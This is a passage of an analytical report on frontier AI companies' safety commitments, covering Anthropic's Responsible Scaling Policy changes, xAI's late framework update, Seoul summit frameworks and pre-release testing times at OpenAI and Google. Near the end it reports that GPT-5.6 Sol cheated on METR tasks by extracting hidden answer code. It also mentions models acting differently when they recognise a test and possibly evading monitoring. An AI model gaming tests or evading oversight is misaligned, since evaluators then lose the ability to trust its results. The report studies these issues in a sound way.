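- have ASL-3 security in place before training an ASL-3 model, and ASL-3 protections against misuse before releasing one;
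- pause training or delay release whenever the safeguards are not ready.

Effective compute is roughly the computing power a model would have needed to reach its performance if training methods had not improved. Anthropic intended its tests to trigger early, when a model would still need about six times more effective compute to become dangerous. It would test again after a fourfold increase, so a model just below the trigger should be tested again before it became dangerous. The three-month rule covered improvements that don't need a large training run, such as better tools.

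Anthropic expected the ASL-3 requirements to become relevant "in the next year or two". It activated them 20 months later, within the forecast period.

### A test three days late

In May 2024, Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* promised a revised version of the policy "soon". Version 2.0 came out on 15 October, 148 days later, but "soon" is too vague to judge whether that was late.

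Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) included the results of the company's first review of its own compliance. Anthropic had finished its most recent round of tests three days after the three-month interval ran out, an overrun ratio of about 1.03. It wrote that its teams had used the extra days to improve the tests and that the delay posed minimal risk. This is believable, and rushing the tests to finish on time would have been worse.

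Anthropic extended the deadline by much more than the test had missed it. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) explains that version 2.0 lengthened the interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Under the new interval, the late test would have been almost three months early. Under version 2.2, a full assessment became necessary after six months, and Anthropic then allowed about another month, "ideally", to finish it. Unless a fourfold jump in effective compute triggered an assessment sooner, the longest gap between finished tests could therefore grow from three months to about seven, with no firm limit on the last month.

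The review also found problems with the tests themselves. Some lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one field, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin, and it admitted that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the tests had seriously underrated its models. Still, these problems matter more than the three-day delay, because underrating a model delays the safeguards that depend on the result.

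### The definition of ASL-4

In one passage of version 1.0, Anthropic committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", which might include the safeguards. Elsewhere it promised only to define the dangerous abilities and the tests to detect them.

Version 2.0 replaced this promise. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would describe the safeguards for each capability threshold "as soon as feasible", and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached it. This moved the deadline for describing ASL-4 safeguards from the first ASL-3 model to the first model that needed ASL-4.

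Anthropic finished some of the promised work. On 31 March 2025, in version 2.1, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme and split its threshold for automated AI research in two. It expected the more advanced thresholds to require ASL-4 safeguards or stronger. When it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections, on 22 May 2025, it announced that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4, so it must have had some tests by then. But it still had not specified the ASL-4 safeguards. Version 2.2 had only one line about protecting models from theft by states and a plan to say more "in a future update". The next major update, in February 2026, dropped the ASL-4 standards.

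### ASL-3 protections and the insider rule

Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not established that it had. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published on the day of the release, reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that a novice might be able to use the model to make something like COVID. The new protections included filters that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, better detection of jailbreaks, and tighter security around the model's weights.

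The protections against misuse were ready on time, when the model was released, although Anthropic chose the release date and could have waited. It is harder to judge whether the security measures were on time, because the 2023 policy required them before training, and an announcement at release does not show when they took effect.

Anthropic also changed what the security had to achieve. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, it published version 2.2, whose one notable change was to a footnote. Previously, the only insiders that ASL-3 security did not have to protect against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 extended this exception to all "sophisticated" insiders, the employees best placed to steal model weights. Anthropic defined them as anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process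 the weights, or who can request temporary access.

Anthropic called this a minor revision. The standard also excluded state programmes that target the company directly, and Anthropic argued that an ASL-3 model would not make them much more dangerous. That argument is weaker for insiders, who could pass the weights to the kind of people the ASL-3 standard is meant to stop.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3 at Anthropic, later said that staff had disagreed about whether ASL-3 required protection against employees with authorised access. He thought such protection was unrealistic in the time available. He also thought Anthropic probably met the narrower standard, without that protection, even before counting its most prominent new measure, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. If he is right, the narrower standard required little that Anthropic did not already have,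 though the broader reading had led it to do more.

| 2023 promise | What happened | By the 2023 text | By the text in force at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every three months | One round finished three days late in 2024 | Late | Late |
| Define ASL-4 abilities before training an ASL-3 model | Thresholds published by 31 March 2025 | Unclear, depends on when training passed the trigger | On time |
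| Have tests for ASL-4 by the same point | Some existed by 22 May 2025 | Unclear | On time |
| Define ASL-4 safeguards, if the promise included them | Never done | Missed | Not yet due |
| ASL-3 misuse protections before public release | Active at release | On time | On time |
| ASL-3 security before training | Announced at release, with insiders narrowed | Unclear | On time |
| Pause if safeguards are not ready | Dropped in February 2026 | Retired | Retired |

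Anthropic's only miss under the rules in force at the time was a three-day delay, but it clearly kept only one of the seven promises on time under the 2023 text.

### The charge that Anthropic moved the requirement

Obsolete argued that Anthropic had abandoned one of its earliest promises by releasing an ASL-3 model without publicly defining ASL-4, and questioned the value of commitments that a company can withdraw without public scrutiny. The newsletter first reported that Anthropic's version history did not flag the change, but later added that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from the same page, did discuss it. The log's October 2024 entry describes four compliance problems, including the three-day delay, but omits the larger change, the new ASL-4 deadline.

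An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that the company could not change the policy at will, since the board had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company also pointed out that its policy named the abilities that would call for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had included detailed warning tests, which the policy lacked.

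Anthropic's best defence is the uncertainty it acknowledged in the original policy, though this excuses a wrong guess about ASL-4 better than a missing definition. The policy compared Anthropic's approach to "building the airplane while flying it" and warned that its ideas about ASL-4 would probably change a lot. Anthropic's 2024 review supports this defence, because even the sixfold margin, one of the policy's few exact numbers, turned out to be impossible for the company to measure. But Anthropic had promised to replace its guess about ASL-4 with a definition by a certain point, and it set that deadline because of the uncertainty. When Anthropic (2026) looked back on the policy, it wrote that it had "hoped" to develop the later levels in more detail, whereas in 2023 it had used the word "commit".

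Anthropic moved the ASL-4 deadline seven months before releasing Claude Opus 4, when it judged its models to be well below the thresholds, so there is little sign that it was escaping an immediate obligation. The insider change is more concerning because it came eight days before a release that depended on meeting the standard. Anthropic may have been clarifying what it had always meant, but meeting a standard that was made easier so close to the release is poor evidence that the work was finished on time.

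Anthropic also argues that the policy forced it to do work it would otherwise have neglected. It says it developed increasingly accurate filters for chemical and biological weapons to comply with ASL-3. According to Karnofsky, researchers prioritised these filters largely because of the policy, and running them took the cooperation of many departments that had other priorities. Both accounts come from people with a stake in the policy, and outsiders cannot observe what Anthropic would have done without it. Other companies have since built similar filters, which could mean either that Anthropic would have built them anyway or that its example spread. The timing favours Anthropic's account, because the misuse protections were ready when a specific model needed them, while the ASL-4 safeguards, which no model yet needed, were never written.

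### Why version 3 dropped the pause

The old policy depended on Anthropic being able to tell when a model had crossed a threshold, which Anthropic found much harder than expected. By early 2026, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results. Such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. Two weeks before version 3 of the policy, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like.

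Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. The research organisation RAND has described security that can stop the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped that governments would get the rest of the industry to follow, but they had been slow to act. Anthropic considered making the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

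Version 3 therefore kept the ASL-3 protections as a commitment but moved security strong enough to resist state attackers into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promised to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It relied instead on the Roadmap's dated goals to push itself to build new safeguards. If a safeguard is late, Anthropic can now go ahead with the model but has to report that it missed a goal, whereas the earlier policy was supposed to delay the model.

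The promise to pause had exceptions from the start. GovAI researchers pointed out that version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival state being close to causing a global catastrophe. Version 2 extended the exception to cases where any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The researchers still thought Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding.

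### Karnofsky's argument and the objections

Karnofsky defended the change mainly by pointing to incentives inside the company. He thought a public target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. Resisting jailbreaks on a few dangerous subjects was such a target, and staff worked hard to reach it. He did not think ASL-4 was achievable, because he saw no plausible way to protect model weights from states within about two years without halting development for a long time. Anthropic's leaders thought such safeguards might become necessary in that period. Teams could either gamble on unlikely breakthroughs or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline would not arrive soon.

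He also worried about pressure on risk assessment. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a higher threshold, it would have to pause while its competitors continued, so it was under great pressure to conclude that the model had not. He had felt this pressure himself, but did not think it had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements. He suspected that the focus on guarding model weights had drawn effort away from less glamorous security work.

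This is a serious argument, and it applies to any safety deadline with a heavy penalty, because a company that must stop when a test goes badly has a reason to design a test that goes well. But removing the penalty is only one solution. Another is to keep the deadline and let someone outside the company, who isn't under the same pressure, judge whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic moved slightly in that direction in version 3.2 of its policy, from April 2026. That version allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers, though the reviews cannot stop a release.

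According to thezvi, the safety levels had been valuable because they bound Anthropic to act as agreed even when this became burdensome, or at least to admit that it had not. He wrote that version 3 instead relies on strong arguments that a model is safe, and that a company can usually convince itself of an argument it needs. He also noted that no rule now requires a model to pass a check before release. GovAI's researchers feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting. But on balance they preferred an honest statement of what Anthropic would do to a promise it probably would not keep, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

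Karnofsky accepted that the threat of embarrassment is weaker than the threat of having to stop training, but expected more specific and realistic goals to make up for it. The Roadmap's results so far do not show whether they do, though its one long delay, on Phase 1 of the isolated environment, came from the kind of decision that a stricter consequence might have changed.

Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025, a year before it happened. During that year, the public policy contained a promise that one of the people advising on it already thought unwise. Anyone outside the company who planned around a pause, such as a regulator or prospective employee, was relying on a commitment with less internal support than its wording suggested.

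thezvi's most practical objection was that Anthropic had dropped its preparations for a pause as well as the promise. In 2023, Anthropic had undertaken to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to stop training. In version 3.1, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but freedom to pause is of little use to a company that cannot afford it. The delay of at least six weeks that Amodei announced in November 2026 shows that Anthropic can hold back a model without having promised to. A safeguard that took a year to build would be a much harder test.

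## xAI's three-month promise and the Seoul summit deadline

On 21 May 2024, the companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris 265 days later, on 10 February 2025. None of them controlled that date, whereas most of Anthropic's early deadlines depended on when it trained or released its own models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok chatbot, published a draft in time for the summit and planned to update it within three months, but took more than six.

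### Who met the Seoul deadline

By about March 2025, METR's list included frameworks from ten of the sixteen original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published none. METR separately listed IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

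MLex (2025) named the four later signatories as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. They joined three days before the deadline, which is too little time to write a framework, so they are best left out of the on-time rate. Magic was on METR's list by March, and Nvidia joined the list later in the year.

The on-time rate for the original sixteen depends on what counts as a framework.

| Way of counting | Companies | Share |
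|---|---|---|
| Any document, including IBM's and Samsung's | 12 of 16 | 75% |
| Framework for severe risks, including xAI's draft | 10 of 16 | 63% |
| Finished framework only | 9 of 16 | 56% |
| As in the second row, without companies that had a framework before Seoul | 7 of 13 | 54% |
| Every part of the commitment met, as judged by the Midas Project | 6 of 16 | 38% |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published frameworks before they signed, so the fourth row is the fairest measure of how well companies forecast their own work. Just over half of the companies that still had to write a framework produced one around the deadline.

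When METR counted again in December 2025, it found twelve frameworks, and Nvidia's was the only one added since March. All six original signatories that had missed the deadline, counting IBM and Samsung, still had no framework for severe risks. By 1 December they were at least 559 days into a task with a 265-day limit, so their overrun ratios were already above 2.1. Nearly every signatory either published around the time of the summit or had still not published ten months later.

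One likely reason is that the summit gave companies an audience on a particular day, and no comparable event followed. Some signatories may also have thought the promise no longer applied to them. The wording collected by AGORA covers only "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company that had stopped building such models could argue that it had nothing to write about, but the text made no exception for such companies.

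### How the Midas Project graded the frameworks

The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, graded all sixteen original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. In a press release of 19 February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten had failed to fulfil every part of the commitment. Six received an F, the same number that lacked a full framework on METR's list, though the release does not include their names. Anthropic had the best grade, a B-.

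The ten companies that failed included Mistral, which had published nothing, and Meta and xAI, which had both published something. The tracker could count all three as failures because the companies had committed to much more than publishing a document. Under the text in AGORA, a framework should set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how the company chose them, give examples of situations that would cross them, and describe what the company will do when a model reaches one. According to a footnote, it should also be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

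These requirements are a fairly good completion test, but applying them takes judgement. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including those it thought had met every part. A stricter reader could therefore have failed all sixteen. The letter grades mix punctuality with quality, so they are less useful for measuring lateness than a plain list of dates. But if only dates counted, a company could meet the deadline with an almost empty document.

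Companies can also weaken a framework after it has been counted as on time, so a score based only on February 2025 would miss the change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported on a panel of reviewers who found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or removed commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why.

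### How late was xAI's update?

xAI published its draft, called the Risk Management Framework, on the day the Paris summit opened. It described the draft as a first iteration and wrote that it planned to release an updated version "within three months". The Midas Project noticed when 10 May passed without one, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported four days later. The update is dated 20 August, 102 days after the target. xAI (2025) did not mention the missed date in it or explain the delay.

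Several press reports place the February draft at the wrong summit. Çelebi, for example, wrote that xAI had released it "at the AI Seoul Summit in February", but the Seoul summit took place in May 2024 and the February summit was in Paris. The mistake conflates the promise that xAI made alongside fifteen other companies with the one it made alone.

The starting date of the second promise is also uncertain, because a second copy of the draft is dated 20 February. In that copy, xAI kept the three-month sentence and changed very little. The main difference is a new exception that lets Grok answer dangerous requests if the information is already easy to find, for instance through an internet search.

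| Promise | Target | Days allowed | Slip | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, if the draft counts as a framework | 10 Feb 2025 | 265 | 0 days | 1.0 |
| Seoul, if only the August version counts | 10 Feb 2025 | 265 | 191 days | 1.7 |
| Update to the draft of 10 February | 10 May 2025 | 89 | 102 days | 2.1 |
| Update to the draft of 20 February | 20 May 2025 | 89 | 92 days | 2.0 |

xAI took about twice as long as planned, whichever of the two February dates is used as the start. The original date is the better one, because readers of the first draft had no reason to expect the three months to restart ten days later.

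The draft delivered less than xAI had promised at Seoul. It left the thresholds as "X%", with possible values in brackets, so nobody could have established whether Grok had breached them. xAI did disclose the gap and set a date for closing it, whereas Mistral published nothing and set no further date.

### What the extra six months produced

In the draft, xAI identified two main gaps. The company still had to choose tests and set thresholds for malicious use, such as help with weapons, and its plans for preventing loss of control over an AI system were "not yet fully developed". The August version partly filled both gaps.

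For malicious use, the draft had listed six public tests, four on biology and two on cybersecurity, each with an example limit. On one of them, a virology test, expert virologists averaged 22.1% and the best model scored 35.4%. The example limit for Grok was 15%, so xAI would have needed safeguards that kept Grok's score well below the experts'. In August, xAI set no limit on any of the six tests. Instead, it worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to build an internal set of harmless and restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and promised to release a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones.

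This is a real threshold, and a refusal rate is arguably closer to what matters than a knowledge score. But xAI keeps the questions private, so outsiders cannot run the test. The limit is also looser than it sounds. A model that answers 4% of restricted questions would pass, but if each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, someone who sent twenty differently worded questions would have a 56% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, so this only illustrates how much the limit might allow.

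For loss of control, the August version kept the draft's suggested limit, a lying rate under 50% on MASK, which tests whether a model lies under pressure. The draft had also given example limits for how strongly a model favours gaining power and how willingly it accepts changes to its values, but xAI dropped these tests. It added a test of sycophancy, or excessive flattery, without setting a threshold. According to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, the danger that a model pursues harmful goals of its own, and the framework as a whole reduces risk very little. That judgement seems fair for loss of control, since a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. xAI blamed part of the difficulty on an industry-wide scientific problem, that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

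xAI made more progress on biological and chemical weapons. In February, it had listed filters among the safeguards it might use. By August, it described filters that check conversations for particular steps in making a weapon, such as getting around controls on supplies. It had identified those steps with outside experts. For cyber attacks, it still relied on training its models to refuse, because outside testers had found the models weaker than human professionals.

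The August version weakened some of the draft's language. The draft committed xAI to notify law enforcement immediately if it learned of an imminent threat, but under the August version, it "may" do so if it decides this is warranted. The draft also called safeguards adequate only if Grok stayed within the thresholds. xAI replaced that rule with a promise to "balance various factors" when deciding on a release, although it still described its two numerical limits as criteria for deployment.

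The August version gave no date for the next one. xAI planned to add thresholds for other tests and to review the framework continuously, but set no deadline for either.

### Later versions and the laws behind them

xAI has published two more versions, and both were written with new laws in mind. The version of 30 December 2025 is called the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. In it, xAI (2025) states that it complies with California's SB 53 and uses the law's definition of catastrophic risk. That lowered the number of victims that makes an event catastrophic from more than a hundred deaths to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries. There were other additions, including examples of security measures and periodic audits by the staff responsible for each risk.

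Otherwise the December text closely follows the August one, from 132 days earlier. It has the same two thresholds and the same sentence about planning to add more. A footnote and a page number from the August version appear in the middle of a sentence about a biology test, which suggests that xAI prepared the new version in a hurry.

The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 is a more thorough rewrite. xAI (2026) borrowed much of its vocabulary from the EU's code of practice, added large-scale manipulation to its list of main risks, and promised a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. It also promised to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, which is a firmer commitment than weighing various factors. However, xAI dropped the 1-in-20 limit and the limit on lying, and published no numbers to replace them.

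| Version | Limit on weapons-related answers | Limit on lying | Next version due |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 drafts | None set, examples only | None set, under 50% as an example | Within three months |
| August 2025 | Under 1 in 20 | Under 1 in 2 | No date |
| December 2025 | Under 1 in 20 | Under 1 in 2 | No date |
| June 2026 | No number | No number | No date |

The June version is therefore the most complete and the hardest to check. It may satisfy regulators, who can ask for details in private, but it is further than the August version from meeting the Seoul requirement that people should be able to assess whether a threshold has been breached. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card on AI companies, says that five companies including xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, but that these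 sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and independent audits. xAI's rank in the index fell from fourth to seventh, and Axios reported that xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek received failing grades overall. The index covers more than frameworks, so the fall does not show that the June version was worse than the previous one.

The only xAI update with a publicly promised date was late, while the two prompted by law came out without any visible delay. Legal deadlines seem to have worked better than a voluntary date at getting a document published, but two versions from one company are weak evidence, and neither law made xAI keep its numerical thresholds.

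### Grok 4 and the safeguards behind the document

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, while the update was overdue. It published no system card with it, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, wrote in Fortune on 17 July. xAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether a card existed or would appear. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, one of xAI's competitors, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had done them properly.

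Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, denied that there had been no testing and said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. If he is right, the safety work was on time and only the public document was missing. That is quite possible, since publishing one requires legal review and agreement on wording that running a test does not. A late framework is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards were late. In August, xAI described its weapons filters as already working but did not say when it had switched them on, so they could have been ready before 10 May or only days before the framework came out.

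Thresholds are different because publishing them is part of the safeguard. A public threshold commits a company in advance to a result that would stop a release. xAI had published no thresholds until August, so no test result for Grok 4 could have broken a public rule. The company may have had private limits, but outsiders could not hold it to them, and it could loosen them after seeing the results.

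The draft would not have covered Grok 4 in any case. xAI had written that it expected the framework to apply to future models "not currently in development", and Grok 4 began training around September 2024, five months before the draft, according to a disclosure attached to xAI's December 2025 framework. xAI removed the restriction to future models in the August version. It would probably have done the same in an update on 10 May, which would have put Grok 4 under a published framework from the day of its release. The lack of a framework covering Grok 4 at release is the clearest consequence of the delay, though it is unclear whether xAI would have changed anything about the model if one had applied.

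Publishing the update on time would probably not have prevented Grok's most visible problems that July, because neither the draft nor the August framework set a limit that those problems would have crossed. The week before Nolan's article, an earlier version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own, and xAI changed the model's instructions to stop this.

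The missing system card also seems inconsistent with the Seoul commitments. xAI had not joined the companies that agreed with the White House in 2023 to publish reports on their major models, but the Seoul signatories promised to publicly report their models' capabilities and limitations. They set no deadline for those reports, so lateness has to be measured from the model's release date. By that measure xAI was at least a month late, since AI Lab Watch records that its first model card came out alongside the August framework. By June 2026, xAI stated on its *Trust & Safety* page that it publishes a detailed card for each of its frontier models.

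## Safety tests and reports fitted to release dates at OpenAI and Google

xAI's late framework was easy to spot because the company had given a deadline and had nothing to show when it arrived. Safety work on a new model leaves fewer traces. The company chooses the release date, and it can keep that date by testing for less time or by publishing the results later. In May 2024, OpenAI squeezed an important set of tests of GPT-4o into one week before a fixed launch. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days before it published a model card. Neither company missed a date that it had announced.

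### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The model was the company's first big opportunity to apply its Preparedness Framework. That July, the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the framework's evaluations into one week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The article relies largely on anonymous sources.

The one-week figure is the most reliable part, because a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed it while defending the team's work. He said a week was enough to complete the tests, but the timing was "squeezed" and the company was rethinking its approach. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held denied on the record that the company had cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. She said OpenAI would allow more time in future, without saying how much.

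The evidence that managers put pressure on the testers is weaker. It comes from three unnamed people, one of whom complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Companies plan launches in advance, so an early invitation proves little about the tests, though it does suggest that nobody expected the results to change the date. Many employees did expect the model to pass. Two named former employees also criticised OpenAI, but in more general terms. Jan Leike, who had co-led its team on the risks of far more advanced AI, wrote after resigning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders described a pattern of rushed safety work, but he had left in February, before these tests.

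The preparations the representative described explain why the date was so secure. In April, he and senior executives agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. His team did dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that the group would have little time. The fallback plan was a sensible way to protect the launch, since after a bad result OpenAI could still have launched on time with the earlier version. But it would only have worked as a safeguard if a week was long enough to find a problem and the advisers had time to recognise it.

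OpenAI also gave red-teamers access to versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, according to the model's system card, as quoted in miclchen's compilation *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. This testing began about ten weeks before the launch and continued for more than five weeks after it. Held said that OpenAI had delayed some multimedia features for further safety work, so the later testing may have covered only features that the public did not yet have. Since the card describes testing in late June, OpenAI must also have finished the card more than five weeks after the launch.

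### From months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Eight people familiar with the matter said staff and outside groups had recently had only days to assess models, with fewer resources than before. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and that a current tester used the word "reckless". Some researchers also claimed that OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

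Published documents support both parts of the comparison for outside testers. OpenAI began recruiting experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its release. In February 2025, METR received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before release. The claims about OpenAI's own staff, and about weaker tests for biological weapons, rest on the unnamed sources. GPT-4 is also a demanding standard, because its testers probably had to invent many of their methods. Later testers could reuse those methods, often on models that were smaller steps forward.

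When a reporter asked about the newspaper's story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework. Automation is a better defence of short testing periods, and OpenAI has since emphasised it. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had put GPT-5.6 through its "most extensive evaluation period yet", combining human red-teaming with large-scale automated testing. "Extensive" could mean more days, more tests or more computing power.

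Automation can save time without lowering the standard, as it did in Anthropic's red-teaming. It can't speed up a laboratory trial with human volunteers in the same way, so it is a weaker excuse for cutting that kind of test. If testing time falls from months to days, the cause might be better tools, fewer tests or both, and an outsider can only tell which from a list of the tests the company planned and ran.

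### How long outside testers had

Outside testers provide the best public evidence on testing time, because some of them publish dates. The table draws mainly on a compilation by miclchen, who used an AI model to gather information from the testers' reports and from system cards, then spot-checked it. Two rows also use companies' answers to a survey in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Apollo Research tests models for deception.

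| Model | Released | Outside tester | Testing time or access before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Sept 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | "15 days" or "three weeks" |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sept 2025 | AISI and Apollo | Under a week |
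| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Early 2026 | Longest of any tester | Over 2 weeks, up to 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Longest of any tester | Over 2 weeks, up to 3 |

The time OpenAI gave testers did not keep falling after the Financial Times report. METR had three weeks for GPT-5, three times as long as for GPT-4.5. Anthropic often gave testers less time than OpenAI did, and AISI's time fell from eight days for Claude Opus 4.5 to three working days for the next model in the list. These are only the disclosed figures, so they may not be typical. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly concludes from a wider review that access before launch is at the developer's discretion and rarely begins more than a few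 weeks ahead.

Even the disclosed figures are hard to compare. The system card for o3 gives 15 days and METR gives three weeks, which would match if OpenAI counted working days. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before release, and delivered preliminary results on 1 August. Yet Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) puts the longest continuous access for that model at between two and three weeks. The two sources may have counted different things, such as days since the first version arrived and days of unbroken access.

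Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most major risks and testing methods. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks, which is exactly 20 business days if the access lasted until the release, but it worked on the evaluation for only three weeks. All the other times in the table are shorter than 20 business days. The longest access to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro was at most three weeks, or about 15 business days.

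Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that more time lets testers design tests for the particular model, fix faulty ones and run them again, making them less likely to miss a dangerous ability or report one that doesn't exist. But longer testing takes up company staff's time and can interfere with the release schedule. Charnock and colleagues think limited access may be enough for a minor update, so three days is not always too short.

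Apollo, though, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it had too little time. It received its first version of the model on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the launch, and thought that developing the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card. Otherwise, readers would have had no way of knowing that a test was missing.

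More testing time does not solve every problem. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success, and METR did not consider either figure robust. It concluded from other evidence that the model did not cross OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR also warned that outsiders need deep access to a company's internal systems to check whether future models have learned to evade monitoring, and that testing before a release does not normally provide this access.

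METR described the kinds of access it had to GPT-5.6 Sol but not how many days it had. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions and that checking for trade secrets was reasonable. Still, testers working under a confidentiality agreement may need the company's permission to tell the public how long they had.

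### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days after the release.

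Critics compared this with three earlier promises. In July 2023, Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publish a report, including safety evaluation results, for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. In October 2023, Google committed to a G7 code of conduct under which developers report their systems' abilities and limitations. It made a similar promise at Seoul in May 2024 and also promised to explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing its models.

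Google's explanation was that the release was experimental. According to Gülen's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025), Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past that stage. Google called the March version "Experimental (03-25)", and a footnote in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists an earlier model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, as also released only as experimental. In the April card, Google promised to publish a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available. By 27 June, when Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025) was last updated, the model was generally available and the technical report was out. Google therefore kept to its own schedule, but it published the full report as many as 94 days after the public could first use the model.

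The White House promise covered public releases that were more powerful than existing models, and Nolan and Kahn thought Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly qualified. Google was advertising it as its most capable model while saying it was too early to document it. There is a reasonable case for waiting, because an experimental model may change within weeks and make a detailed report out of date. But the "experimental" label described Google's plans for the model and did not affect what people could do with it on the first day.

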